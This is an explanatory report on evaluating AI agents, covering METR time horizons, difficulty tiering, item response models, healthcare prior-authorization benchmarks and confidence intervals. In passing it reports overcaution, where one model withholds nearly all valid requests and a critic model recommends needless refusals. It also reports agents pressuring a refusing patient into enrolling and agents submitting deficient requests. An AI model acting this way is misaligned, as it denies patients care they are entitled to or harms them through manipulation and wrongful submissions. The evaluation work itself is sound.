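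Task creators estimated these times rather than measuring them. A creator already knows where the decisive evidence is and may underestimate how long someone else would take to find it. Counting the longest tasks as 40 hours also lowers the average.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has gone furthest in using human time to measure task difficulty. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours (the square root of 1 × 4).

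METR then runs an agent several times on each task and fits a curve that relates its success to human time. The curve has this form:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. If an agent has a two-hour horizon and β is 1, using natural logarithms, its predicted success rate is 80% on a 30-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. The horizon measures how long the work takes a person, not how long the agent runs.

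This method is weakest for very long tasks. The suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those. The tasks also overlap. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) groups about 230 tasks into about 80 families of similar problems, so they provide less evidence than as many unrelated tasks would.

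The shortage of long tasks leaves estimates for strong agents very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026), reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. The creators of DAYJOB's healthcare tasks estimate that nearly a third of them take longer than 16 hours, so measuring human times for similar work would be expensive.

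How long a task takes a person predicts an agent's average success over many tasks better than its success on any one task. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Knowing that a credit file takes an analyst two hours would therefore help little in predicting whether a particular agent will complete it.

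Difficulty for agents also rises unevenly with human time. METR fits its curve on the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly changed between two and 30 minutes of human time, then rose steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

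The human times depend on how METR treats failed attempts. If three people finish a task in two hours each and a fourth gives up after six, the average of the successful attempts is still two hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. The estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. People may also fail because they get bored or misread an instruction, so neither treatment is clearly right.

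How long a task takes also depends on experience. METR's professionals start each task without background, like a new hire, and METR believes its times overstate how long someone familiar with the project would need. The difference could be large in regulated work. A nurse who has reviewed hundreds of sleep-study requests already knows the nine criteria, whereas a new reviewer has to find and read the policy.

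Task length also doesn't capture everything that makes work difficult. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at work requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. A regulated case can require both calculation and judgment, such as calculating a borrower's debt ratio and then deciding whether an explanation for late payments is credible.

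### Ranking tasks by agents' scores

To find out which tasks are hard for agents, designers can run some agents and rank the tasks by the results. Liu and colleagues did this for EvoCowork, which has 60 tasks in each of four categories: presentations, documents, spreadsheets and cross-office work. A cross-office task requires several consistent files, such as a workbook and a report based on it.

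The panel was one model, Claude Sonnet 5, in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenHands. The model attempted each task once in each harness and could earn partial credit. Liu and colleagues averaged the three scores and ranked the tasks within each category. The 20% with the highest scores became Easy, the next 30% Medium, the next 30% Hard and the last 20% Expert. In a category of 60 tasks, the tiers therefore hold 12, 18, 18 and 12 tasks. The table gives the panel's average scores out of 100.

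| Category | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentations | 97.4 | 37.8 | 16.9 | 7.6 |
| Documents | 86.9 | 58.8 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Spreadsheets | 77.3 | 49.9 | 25.8 | 4.9 |
| Cross-office | 69.9 | 19.7 | 7.8 | 0.1 |

The difficulty labels are relative to each category. A fifth of the tasks in a category are labeled Easy and a fifth Expert, however hard the category is overall, so tasks with the same label can differ in difficulty across categories. Scores on Medium document tasks, for example, were three times as high as scores on Medium cross-office tasks.

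The decline from Easy to Expert is also guaranteed, because the table reports the same scores that were used to create the tiers. Even equally difficult tasks would show it. If an agent had a 50% chance of passing each of 240 tasks and attempted each one three times, on average 30 tasks would have three passes, 90 would have two, 90 would have one and 30 would have none. Sorting them into the same 20/30/30/20 tiers would give pass rates of 87.5%, 66.7%, 33.3% and 12.5%. New attempts at the same tasks, kept in the same tiers, would give about 50% in every tier.

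Real tasks differ in difficulty, but any ranking based on three attempts also partly reflects luck. The Expert tier includes both hard tasks and tasks on which the panel was unlucky, so comparing the panel with other agents on this tier is unfair. In the imaginary benchmark, an equally good agent from outside the panel would score 50% on the Expert tasks and the panel 12.5%, so the outside agent would appear four times better.

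This effect could help explain a pattern in EvoCowork's results. On the 12 Expert cross-office tasks, Sonnet 5 scored between 0.0 and 0.3 in the three harnesses on the panel, but 6.1 in mini-SWE-agent, which was not on the panel. It also scored higher in mini-SWE-agent on cross-office work overall (28.0 against 20.3 to 23.3), so the harness may account for some of the difference, but selection would produce a gap in the same direction.

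Liu and colleagues ran a fairer check by keeping the labels fixed and testing GLM 5.3, a model that had not been used to sort the tasks, in four harnesses. Average scores almost always fell from one tier to the next, so the labels reflect more than chance variation in Sonnet 5's results. But some gaps between tiers were much smaller than the panel's. In Claude Code, GLM 5.3 scored 27.1 on Medium cross-office tasks and 22.8 on Hard ones, while the panel scored 19.7 and 7.8.

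Document tasks were the exception, with GLM 5.3 in OpenHands later scoring 21.3 on the Expert tasks and only 10.4 on the Hard ones. All three panel agents had scored zero on 20 of the 60 document tasks, but the Expert tier had room for only 12. The scores could not show which of the 20 were harder, so Liu and colleagues broke the tie by structural category and then by identification number.

Agents' failures also don't show whether a task is hard or broken. If the answer key is wrong, as in some of τ-bench's airline tasks, even good agents fail and the task looks Expert-level. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by confirming that the reference solution to each of the 240 tasks earns full marks on the programmed checks. Another safeguard is to have a person complete the task, as Chen and colleagues' annotators did for χ-Bench.

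Difficulty tiers based on agents' results also become outdated. A Hard label means that particular agents did badly at a particular time, and later agents may complete the task easily. EvoCowork's top tier has stayed difficult so far. Five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, scored between 3.5 and 6.1 on its Expert cross-office tasks. METR, however, reported at the start of 2026 that the latest models failed relatively few of the tasks in its suite.

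Designers can relabel the tasks with a newer panel, but each relabeling puts the tasks that current agents fail into the Hard tier, so scores on that tier stay low even while agents improve. If agents passed 10% of Hard tasks in both 2026 and 2027, the two scores could come from different sets of tasks. To measure progress, designers need to keep the old labels or report which tasks have moved.

A separate calibration panel of agents prevents circular results, but the difficulty tiers can still become outdated. Designers sort the tasks using the panel's attempts and leave those agents out of the comparison by tier. The panel should include several model families, since one model run in three harnesses may fail the same tasks each time. If there are too few agents to set some aside, designers can sort the tasks using half of each agent's attempts and report the other half. Luck in the first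 half then doesn't affect the reported scores, although the tiers still favor agents whose weaknesses differ from the panel's.

### Separating task difficulty from agent ability

An item response model, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each agent together. A common version is:

P(agent j passes task i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ)))

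The ability of agent j is θⱼ, and the difficulty of task i is bᵢ. When they are equal, the agent has a 50% chance of passing. The task's discrimination, aᵢ, sets how sharply it separates weak agents from strong ones. The simpler Rasch model sets every aᵢ to 1. Software finds the values that best fit the observed passes and failures. Because only the difference between θ and b matters, designers also have to fix a zero point, such as the average ability of the panel.

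Take three tasks and two agents in the simpler version:

| Task | Difficulty b | Older agent (θ = 0) | Newer agent (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 73% | 95% |
| B | 1 | 27% | 73% |
| C | 3 | 5% | 27% |

Task B would look hard to a panel of older agents and easy to newer ones. Its difficulty in the model is 1 in both cases, because the model attributes the change in pass rate to the agents.

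The model can also connect panels that attempted different tasks. Suppose the older agent tried only A and B, while the newer one tried only B and C. Their results on B show how far apart their abilities are. If the log-odds of passing B, log(P / (1 − P)), are −1 for the older agent and 1 for the newer one, their abilities differ by 2. Designers can then put all three tasks on one scale. When a benchmark becomes too easy for agents, its designers can add harder tasks and keep some old ones to link the two sets of results.

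Discrimination helps to find faulty tasks. If aᵢ is near zero, strong and weak agents pass the task about equally often, and the grade may depend on something other than the quality of the work. If aᵢ is negative, weak agents pass more often than strong ones, as could happen on a refusal task that an agent passes by doing nothing. Discrimination also helps designers choose tasks when they can run only part of a benchmark, because tasks with high discrimination and a difficulty close to the agents' ability give the most information.

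METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, with the logarithm of human time in place of b and the logarithm of the agent's horizon in place of θ. Two tasks that take people equally long therefore count as equally hard for agents. Fithian relaxed the assumed link between human time and agent difficulty with item response models and flexible curves. The resulting horizon estimates gave better predictions in cross-validation, which tests a model on data left out of the fitting.

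If every agent fails a task, an item response model's best-fitting difficulty for that task is infinitely high, so the model would not have separated EvoCowork's 20 zero-score document tasks by difficulty either. Designers can keep the estimates finite by assuming in advance that extreme difficulties are unlikely, but then the assumption, not the data, determines how difficult such tasks are rated.

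A single ability number per agent can also be too simple. In χ-Bench, GPT-5.5 in Codex led in PA but almost never passed in CM, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code did somewhat better in CM than in PA (32.0% against 24.0%). No single difficulty value for the CM tasks fits both agents. A statistical model with a separate ability for each domain would fit better, but it would have only 25 tasks for estimating each ability.

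χ-Bench has a fair amount of data for such an analysis, with 90 attempts per task, although many of its 30 configurations share a model or a harness and so tend to fail in similar ways. Chen and colleagues have released the records of their experiments. Researchers could estimate a difficulty for each UM task and compare it with the number of policy criteria, while allowing for the stage at which the agent takes over. That would test whether long policies make UM cases hard, or whether the Easy band simply contains more cases of a kind that agents already handle well.

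## Sorting tasks by how the case should end

Pass rates in χ-Bench's three PA difficulty bands differ by less than four percentage points. When Chen and colleagues grouped the same tasks by terminal status, the gap between the best and worst groups was 36 points.

### What each ending requires

An insurer's reviewer does different work depending on how the case should end. In χ-Bench, an approval letter states the approved procedure, an authorization number and how long the approval is valid. A denial letter names the criteria the patient did not meet, cites the policy and explains how to appeal and by when. Denials must also go through a physician. To pend a request, the agent lists the missing documents or clinical data and sets a deadline for the reply.

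On the clinic's side, the agent checks every document the insurer requires. If all are present and adequate, it submits the packet. If a therapy note lacks measurable goals, the agent has to ask the doctor for an addendum. If a required document doesn't exist, the agent has to work with the doctor to gather the evidence before submitting anything.

Different mistakes also harm different people. Undark's *Will AI Fix Prior Authorization — or Make It Worse?* (2026) describes prior authorization as a check on spending where cheaper alternatives exist, but notes that patients may abandon treatment while waiting for a decision. If an insurer's agent wrongly approves a request, the insurer pays for care outside its policy, and the patient may have an unnecessary procedure. If it wrongly denies one, the patient has to appeal, pay or go without. If it pends one needlessly, the patient waits and the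 clinic has more work, although the final decision may still be correct.

Both risks can arise with the same procedure. KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* reports that a Medicare program using AI now requires prior authorization for kyphoplasty, a spinal fracture surgery that a Medicare advisory commission's report flagged as overused. Wrongly approving the surgery could lead to an operation the patient doesn't need, and wrongly denying it could leave someone with a fractured spine waiting for an operation that would help.

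An agent's builder may notice only one kind of error. In *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026), a second model criticizes each recommendation on whether to insure a business. This raised accuracy from 92% to 96% and cut false positives, such as wrongly accepted risky policies, by 72%. The extra $0.26 per case is tiny compared with a large claim. But the system was too cautious in about 3% of cases, recommending needless refusals or onerous conditions, and much of the harm from these errors falls on applicants.

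### Prior authorization: most passes come from eight tasks

The table shows how the 25 PA tasks divide by terminal status and difficulty band, with results pooled across all 30 configurations.

| Terminal status | Easy | Moderate | Hard | All tasks | pass@1 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted to insurer | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 37.8% | 20.8% |
| Returned for documents | 0 | 9 | 3 | 12 | 1.6% | 0.3% |
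| More evidence needed | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.2% | 0.0% |

The status names are slightly misleading. The lung-cancer scan request is grouped under "returned for documents", but the agent completes it by adding the missing documents and resubmitting the packet, so the label describes the obstacle in the case rather than how it ends.

The eight submitted tasks make up a third of the domain but account for about 91% of its passes. An agent that passed every attempt at these tasks and failed everything else would score 32% in PA, above the best configuration's 29.3%. The overall PA score therefore mostly measures how well agents submit packets that are already in order, rather than how well they repair deficient ones.

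A competent person can complete at least some of the other 17 tasks. The healthcare worker completed five PA tasks, including two returned for documents and one that needed more evidence. But three successes by one person can't rule out faults in the remaining tasks. Nine of the PA tasks were not passed by any configuration in 90 attempts. Chen and colleagues explain that the grading criteria for these nine require a specific set of documents that no agent produced. The agents may have missed a real requirement, or the criteria may be too narrow.

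### How terminal status hides the effect of difficulty

All five "more evidence" tasks are in the Easy band, because the band depends on the number of documents on the insurer's list, which is zero for these tasks. Agents nearly always fail them, which lowers the Easy average. Difficulty and terminal status vary together (confounding), so a comparison by difficulty alone mixes their effects.

The published tables are enough to separate the two for the submitted tasks. The pass counts below are out of 90 attempts per task, rounded to whole numbers.

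| Group of PA tasks | Tasks | Attempts | Passes | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Easy tasks | 7 | 630 | 98 | 15.6% |
| Minus "more evidence" tasks | 5 | 450 | 10 | 2.2% |
| Leaves Easy submitted tasks | 2 | 180 | 88 | 48.9% |
| All submitted tasks | 8 | 720 | 272 | 37.8% |
| Minus Easy submitted tasks | 2 | 180 | 88 | 48.9% |
| Leaves Moderate and Hard submitted tasks | 6 | 540 | 184 | 34.1% |

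Among tasks that should end in submission, agents therefore passed about 49% of attempts at Easy tasks and 34% at the others. This 15-point gap is more than four times the gap between the Easy and Hard bands across all tasks.

The tables also limit how the last group's passes could divide between Moderate and Hard. Agents passed 146 attempts in the Moderate band and 55 in the Hard band, and only 17 of these 201 passes were on tasks returned for documents. If all 17 were in the Moderate band, agents passed 129 of 360 attempts at Moderate submitted tasks (36%). If none were, they passed 146 (41%). By the same reasoning, they passed between 38 and 55 of the 180 attempts at Hard submitted tasks (21% to 31%). Pass rates on submitted tasks therefore fell from 49% to about 36–41% and then to 21–31% as the number of required documents rose.

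This pattern only weakly supports the difficulty rule, because the Easy and Hard bands each contain just two submitted tasks. The Easy figure of 49% could come from two tasks that agents passed about half the time, or from one they passed in 80 of 90 attempts and another they passed in only 8 of 90. One unusually clear chart could account for much of the difference between bands. More attempts on the same two cases would measure those cases more precisely, but would not show whether other cases with short document lists are also easy. A confidence interval that treated the 180 attempts as 180 separate cases would be far too narrow.

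The comparison cannot extend to the other statuses, because no PA task that needs more evidence is Moderate or Hard, and no task returned for documents is Easy. Separating difficulty from terminal status throughout the domain would require several tasks for every combination of the two that can occur in practice.

### Insurance review: approvals, denials and the peer-to-peer puzzle

The 25 UM tasks consist of nine approvals, ten denials, five pends and one case in which the plan does not require coverage. They begin at different stages, because staff often take over cases that colleagues have already started. The table shows pass@1 for each combination of starting stage and terminal status, with the number of tasks in parentheses. The bottom row shows the average for each column, weighted by the number of tasks.

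| Starting stage | Approved | Denied | Pended | Coverage not required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | 26.7% (1) | 13.9% (2) | 1.1% (1) | 0.0% (1) |
| Triage | 40.0% (2) | 0.0% (1) | 2.2% (1) | – |
| Nurse review | 22.2% (2) | 9.4% (4) | 0.6% (2) | – |
| Physician review | 7.2% (2) | 0.0% (1) | 11.1% (1) | – |
| Peer-to-peer call | 56.1% (2) | 53.9% (2) | – | – |
| All stages | 30.9% (9) | 17.3% (10) | 3.1% (5) | 0.0% (1) |

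At every starting stage, agents did better on cases that should be approved than on those that should be denied. The gap is wider without the peer-to-peer tasks, at 23.7% for approvals and 8.2% for denials. Agents almost never handled a pend correctly, except in the single pended case that starts at physician review. But most cells in the table contain only one or two tasks, and the table does not separate status from medical specialty or the number of policy criteria.

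Chen and colleagues call peer-to-peer the hardest stage, yet it has the highest pass rates in the table, far above the 21% for triage, the next-best stage.

An error in the table is possible but unlikely. Weighting each cell by its task count gives about 420 passes in 2,250 attempts, which matches the UM average of 18.7%. The pended cell in the peer-to-peer row is correctly blank, because these calls must end in approval or denial. If someone had swapped this row with another, the blank would probably be in the wrong place.

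Chen and colleagues may have been describing how demanding they expected the conversation to be, rather than how often agents failed. A live argument can be the hardest step even though the tasks that begin with it are easier overall. In those tasks, a nurse and a physician have already reviewed the request, so the agent can read their work and has fewer irreversible steps left to get wrong.

One successful attempt, by Kimi K2.6 running in OpenClaw, fits this explanation. The agent handled a call about a 58-year-old man whose doctor wanted a CT scan with a virtual reconstruction of the upper digestive tract. It read the earlier reviews and found the policy that classifies the procedure as unproven. During a three-turn conversation, the doctor conceded that nobody had tried a conventional examination under sedation and that the evidence included no randomized trials. The agent upheld the denial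 and sent the letters.

The doctor concedes quickly, so another possible explanation is that Claude Opus 4.7, the language model playing the doctor, gives way more readily than a real physician would. Its instructions are to argue for the clinic using facts from the chart, but they may not make it a stubborn opponent. Researchers could test this by having physicians play the doctor in the same four cases.

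Having fewer outcomes to choose from may also help. Agents at earlier stages can pend or route a case too, but here the agent can only approve or deny it, so it can't fail by wrongly pending or routing. An agent that guessed would choose correctly about half the time, though guessing can't explain the whole result because a pass also requires sound reasoning and the right policy citation.

Peer-to-peer work could still be hard because agents may not recognize when a call is needed. These four tasks start at the call, so their high scores in the table don't show whether an agent would have arranged it. In χ-Bench's experiment with one agent at the clinic and another at the insurer, five cases required a peer-to-peer call, but no agent requested one in any of them. Two calls took place in cases that did not require them. GPT-5.5 played both sides, so other models might do better.

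### Only one accepted ending in care management

The CM tasks have no breakdown by terminal status, because each one should end with an enrolled patient and a care plan. With a Refusing patient, an attempt passes only if the agent respects the patient's autonomy and still obtains an explicit yes, so closing the case after a refusal counts as a failure.

This rule conflicts with one of Chen and colleagues' case analyses. A patient with kidney failure and diabetes told GPT-5.4 that he was doing fine with his routine and that every program added paperwork. The agent kept changing its offer until he agreed. Chen and colleagues classify this as illegitimate consent, a label they gave to 337 failed attempts. They note that a clear refusal is final under the handbook after limited clarification, and conclude that the agent should have offered written information and closed the case. The scoring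 rule would have counted that as a failure too.

Some patients who first refuse change their minds for legitimate reasons. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 told a reluctant heart patient plainly what the program could and could not do, promised not to contact her daughter, and obtained clear consent. The benchmark can test whether an agent persuades patients ethically. But it has no cases in which the agent should accept a refusal, so it can't test whether the agent knows when to stop or would try to enroll everyone.

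### What an overall score hides

Two hypothetical agents review the 24 UM cases that should end in approval, denial or a pend. Each reaches the right decision in 14 of them, or 58%.

| Correct decision | Cases | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 9 | 9 approved | 4 approved, 5 pended |
| Deny | 10 | 4 denied, 6 approved | 5 denied, 5 pended |
| Pend | 5 | 1 pended, 4 approved | 5 pended |

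Agent A wrongly approves ten requests, while Agent B needlessly delays ten. An insurer worried about unnecessary surgery would have good reason to prefer Agent B, and a patient waiting for cancer treatment would have good reason to prefer Agent A. Both need to know which kind of error each agent makes, which the overall score doesn't show.

Pass rates by terminal status would show part of the difference, since Agent A passes every case that should be approved and Agent B passes every case that should be pended. Showing what the agents did when they failed requires a confusion matrix, a table like the one above that counts an agent's decisions for each correct decision.

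In χ-Bench, an agent can fail a task without making a wrong decision. It could correctly deny a request but cite the wrong section of policy, or run out of time before deciding. In nearly half of the 1,952 failed PA attempts that Chen and colleagues analyzed, the agent skipped a required step, timed out, looped or stopped acting. Low scores on deficient packets are therefore not enough to show that agents submit too readily.

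*Hard to Halt* (Nie, Chung and colleagues, 2026) did find such a bias in a different test. Agents filled in authorization requests for genetic sequencing, using 836 synthetic patient records, some of which had faults that should have stopped the agent from submitting. Gemini 3 Pro completed about 95% of its tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 about 94%, but both almost always submitted the deficient requests. Gemini 3 Pro could recognize most of the faults, since it correctly identified 91% of them when given the records without the browser task.

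Stanford Medicine (2026) describes a similar failure in HealthAdminBench. An equipment order requires a face-to-face evaluation, but the one in the patient's chart is more than six months old. The agent should stop and record why the order is invalid. Many agents carry on, and some try to fax the incomplete paperwork. Splitting scores by type of work would not isolate this failure. Claude Opus 4.6 with a computer-use harness completed 73.3% of equipment orders (*HealthAdminBench*, 2026), but that figure combines orders that should go ahead with orders that should stop.

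Models can also be biased toward withholding requests. *AutoOnboarder* (Arora and Liu, 2026) extended Nie and colleagues' simulator to 23 kinds of fault and tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on 39 valid and 141 deficient cases. The model submitted only six of the 180 requests and withheld 38 of the 39 valid ones. Arora and Liu suspect that vendors' unannounced changes to their models explain much of the contrast with the earlier study. But they also used a different model and harder cases, so comparing the results doesn't show how any one model changed.

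A simple average would have made Gemini 3.5 Flash look competent. Scored only on whether to submit or withhold each request, it was right in 137 of the 180 cases (76%), submitting one valid request and withholding 136 deficient ones. A program that never submitted anything would have been right in 78% of cases.

Arora and Liu avoid rewarding this behavior by scoring the two groups separately and giving them equal weight:

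S = ½ × (success rate on valid cases) + ½ × (success rate on deficient cases)

Applied only to the decision to submit, this formula gives Gemini 3.5 Flash about 50%, the same as an agent that always submits or one that never does. The benchmark's actual score is stricter, because the form must be perfect in a valid case and the agent must give the correct reason for withholding it in a deficient one. The model scored 0% on valid cases and 63.8% on deficient ones, for an average of 31.9%.

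The direction of the bias can depend on the setup as much as on the model. Arora and Liu had a coding agent adjust another agent's prompt, model and harness to suit the task. They did this three times from the same starting point with the same training cases. The resulting agents submitted 18, 37 and 2 of the 39 valid requests.

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces *SafeActBench*, which includes a group of 175 tasks where the agent should investigate and then take no action, and another of 131 where it should gather evidence and take exactly one action. An agent that does nothing fails both groups, because the grader also checks the investigation. The table shows three configurations, with overall scores that also include the benchmark's other tasks.

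| Model and harness | Overall | Should not act | Should act once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 65.4% | 65.7% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in DeepSeek Harness | 63.0% | 49.1% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Inspect | 57.5% | 56.0% | 49.6% |

The first two configurations differ by only 2.4 points overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol is much better at holding back and DeepSeek-V4-Flash is much better at acting. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's pattern reverses when it runs in a different harness. A company choosing between these configurations would learn more from the separate scores than from the total.

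Designers can also build a bias into their tasks deliberately. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) describes appeal-review cases that target three weaknesses: defaulting to approval whatever the criteria, giving in to a doctor's unsupported claim of urgency, and judging the medical question before checking whether the denial notice was valid. If all three produced the same wrong approval, a confusion matrix would show the pattern, but evaluators would have to read the agent's reasoning to find the cause.

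### Putting a cost on each error

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents*, propose a score that gives different errors different weights. It concerns escalation, the decision to pass a case to a human:

U = u_TP × TP + u_TN × TN − c_FN × FN − c_FP × FP

TP counts correct decisions to escalate, and TN counts correct decisions not to. FN counts missed escalations, and FP counts unnecessary ones. Each u is the value of a correct decision, and each c is the penalty for an error. If missing an emergency is worse than alerting a nurse unnecessarily, c_FN should be larger than c_FP. Yao and colleagues require designers to declare the u and c values before the evaluation and have a clinical governance group review them. Otherwise, someone could choose penalties that favor a preferred agent.

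Insurance decisions have more than two endings, so they need a cost for each kind of mistake:

Total cost = sum of c(s, d) × N(s, d)

Here s is the correct decision, d is the agent's decision and N(s, d) is the number of cases with that combination. The cost is zero when s and d match. Suppose each wrong approval costs $4,000 and each needless pend costs $300 in staff time and delay. Agent A's ten wrong approvals would then cost $40,000, and Agent B's ten needless pends would cost $3,000. If the pended requests were for urgent cancer treatment, a fair cost for delay might be high enough to make Agent B's errors more costly than Agent A's.

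Deciding how much each kind of error should count is hard, because an insurer can estimate what it spends on an unnecessary operation more easily than anyone can price a month of untreated pain. Separate error rates let readers apply their own values, which a single weighted score does not. The weighted score also depends on how many cases of each kind the benchmark contains, and that mix may differ from an insurer's caseload.

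### Approval decisions in other benchmarks

*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces EntCollabBench, which also compares agents' approval decisions with reference answers. The benchmark's 100 approval tasks concern finance, legal and procurement requests at a simulated company. Each policy rule leads to one of five decisions: approve, reject, require documents, require preapproval or not applicable. A program computes the correct decision from the rules. The agent must also cite those rules and flag missing information.

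DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 80% of the 80 single-step approval tasks, whereas the best score on χ-Bench's insurance reviews (UM) was 41.3%. But in the single-step tasks, the agent only has to read documents and give a verdict, without routing the case through several reviewers or sending letters. On the 20 approval tasks with several stages, the best score was 40%.

Yu and colleagues' main results combine all five decisions into one approval score. If 16 of the 80 single-step tasks called for more documents, an agent could fail all 16 and still score 80%. A low score can also have causes other than bias. MiMo-V2-Flash passed only 8.75% of the single-step tasks, partly because it kept rereading the same policies without reaching a decision.

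Researchers can use paired cases to vary the correct ending while keeping the rest of the case the same. *InsClaimBench* (2026) has 3,780 synthetic insurance claims in 375 families. Each family has a base claim and versions of it in which selected facts change to reverse one judgment, while unrelated evidence stays the same. When a new fact should have reversed a broader finding, such as whether an exclusion applied, the six models tested got the altered version wrong in 29% to 40% of the cases where they had judged the original correctly.

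χ-Bench could use the same method. In its sleep-study task, the patient has a sleepiness score of 14, and the policy requires at least 10. A second version could give him a score of 8 and keep the rest of the chart the same. If that criterion is mandatory, the first request should end in approval and the second should not. Both cases would have the same policy, the same number of criteria and the same starting stage, so a large difference in pass rates would be hard to attribute to any of those. The pair would still be less informative than two unrelated cases about how agents handle insurance reviews in general, because both versions share one patient and one policy.

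## How much a score on a few dozen tasks can show

Claude Opus 4.6 passed 28.0% of its attempts on χ-Bench. If Chen and colleagues had built 75 other tasks by the same method, the score would almost certainly have differed, because some of the new tasks would have suited the agent better and others worse. A confidence interval estimates how large that difference could be.

### The standard error of a pass rate

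Suppose an agent attempts N unrelated tasks once each, and has a probability p of passing a task picked at random. Count each pass as 1 and each failure as 0. The average result is p, and the variance, which is the average squared distance from p, is:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)(0 − p)² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent results add up, so the number of passes has a variance of N × p(1 − p). Turning that number into a rate means dividing it by N, which divides the variance by N². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

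SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

The central limit theorem says that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve, or normal distribution. About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its center, so the usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 × SE. Nobody knows the true p, so evaluators put the observed score in its place. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed this approach for language model benchmarks. For a score of 28%, it gives these intervals:

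| Tasks | Standard error (points) | Margin (points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.0 | ±17.6 | 10.4% to 45.6% |
| 50 | 6.3 | ±12.4 | 15.6% to 40.4% |
| 75 | 5.2 | ±10.2 | 17.8% to 38.2% |
| 300 | 2.6 | ±5.1 | 22.9% to 33.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | ±2.8 | 25.2% to 30.8% |

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. Going from 75 tasks to 300 would cut the margin from 10 points to 5, and cutting it to 2.5 would take 1,200.

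### How the bootstrap produces χ-Bench's intervals

Chen and colleagues report the leading score as 28.0% (+8.9, −8.4), or 19.6% to 36.9%. They used a task-level percentile bootstrap, which estimates how much a score would vary by repeatedly resampling the benchmark's own tasks:

1. Average the three attempts at each task. This gives 75 task scores, each equal to 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.
2. Draw 75 of these scores at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some tasks come up several times, and on average just over a third of them do not come up at all.
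3. Average the 75 scores drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, typically thousands.
5. Sort the averages. The values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% are the limits of the interval.

The published totals are enough to check the result by hand. Opus 4.6 passed 63 attempts, solved 14 tasks every time and solved 29 at least once. It must therefore have passed 14 tasks three times, six tasks twice and nine tasks once, and failed the other 46 every time. The variance of these task scores is 0.157, so the standard error is √(0.157 / 75), or 4.6 points, and the margin is ±9.0 points. This is very close to the bootstrap result, and smaller than the ±10.2 in the table because three attempts per task give a more precise score than one.

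Step 2 draws whole tasks rather than single attempts because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Treating the 225 attempts as independent would give a margin of ±5.9 points, which is too small.

Scores for a single domain are much less certain. For Opus 4.6's 41.3% in UM, the same calculation gives an interval of about 22% to 60%.

### Why the normal approximation fails for low scores

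A bell curve describes low scores on small benchmarks poorly. An agent with a true pass rate of 4% will pass three of 75 tasks on average. It can't pass fewer than zero but could pass six or seven, so the distribution of possible scores is lopsided.

Putting the observed score into the formula for the standard error makes this worse. An unlucky agent gets a low score, which produces a small standard error, so the interval is narrowest when the score is furthest below the true rate. With a true rate of 4%, an agent will pass one task or none about 19% of the time, and in both cases the upper limit of the normal interval is below 4%. The interval also misses in the rare cases where the score is far too high, so in total a "95%" interval misses the true rate about 20% of the time.

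Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured this problem with simulated benchmarks. They drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 sets in total. They computed intervals by several methods and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate.

With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time. These figures are averages over all true rates from 0 to 1, so they overstate how often the intervals contain the true rate when scores are low, as is common in regulated work.

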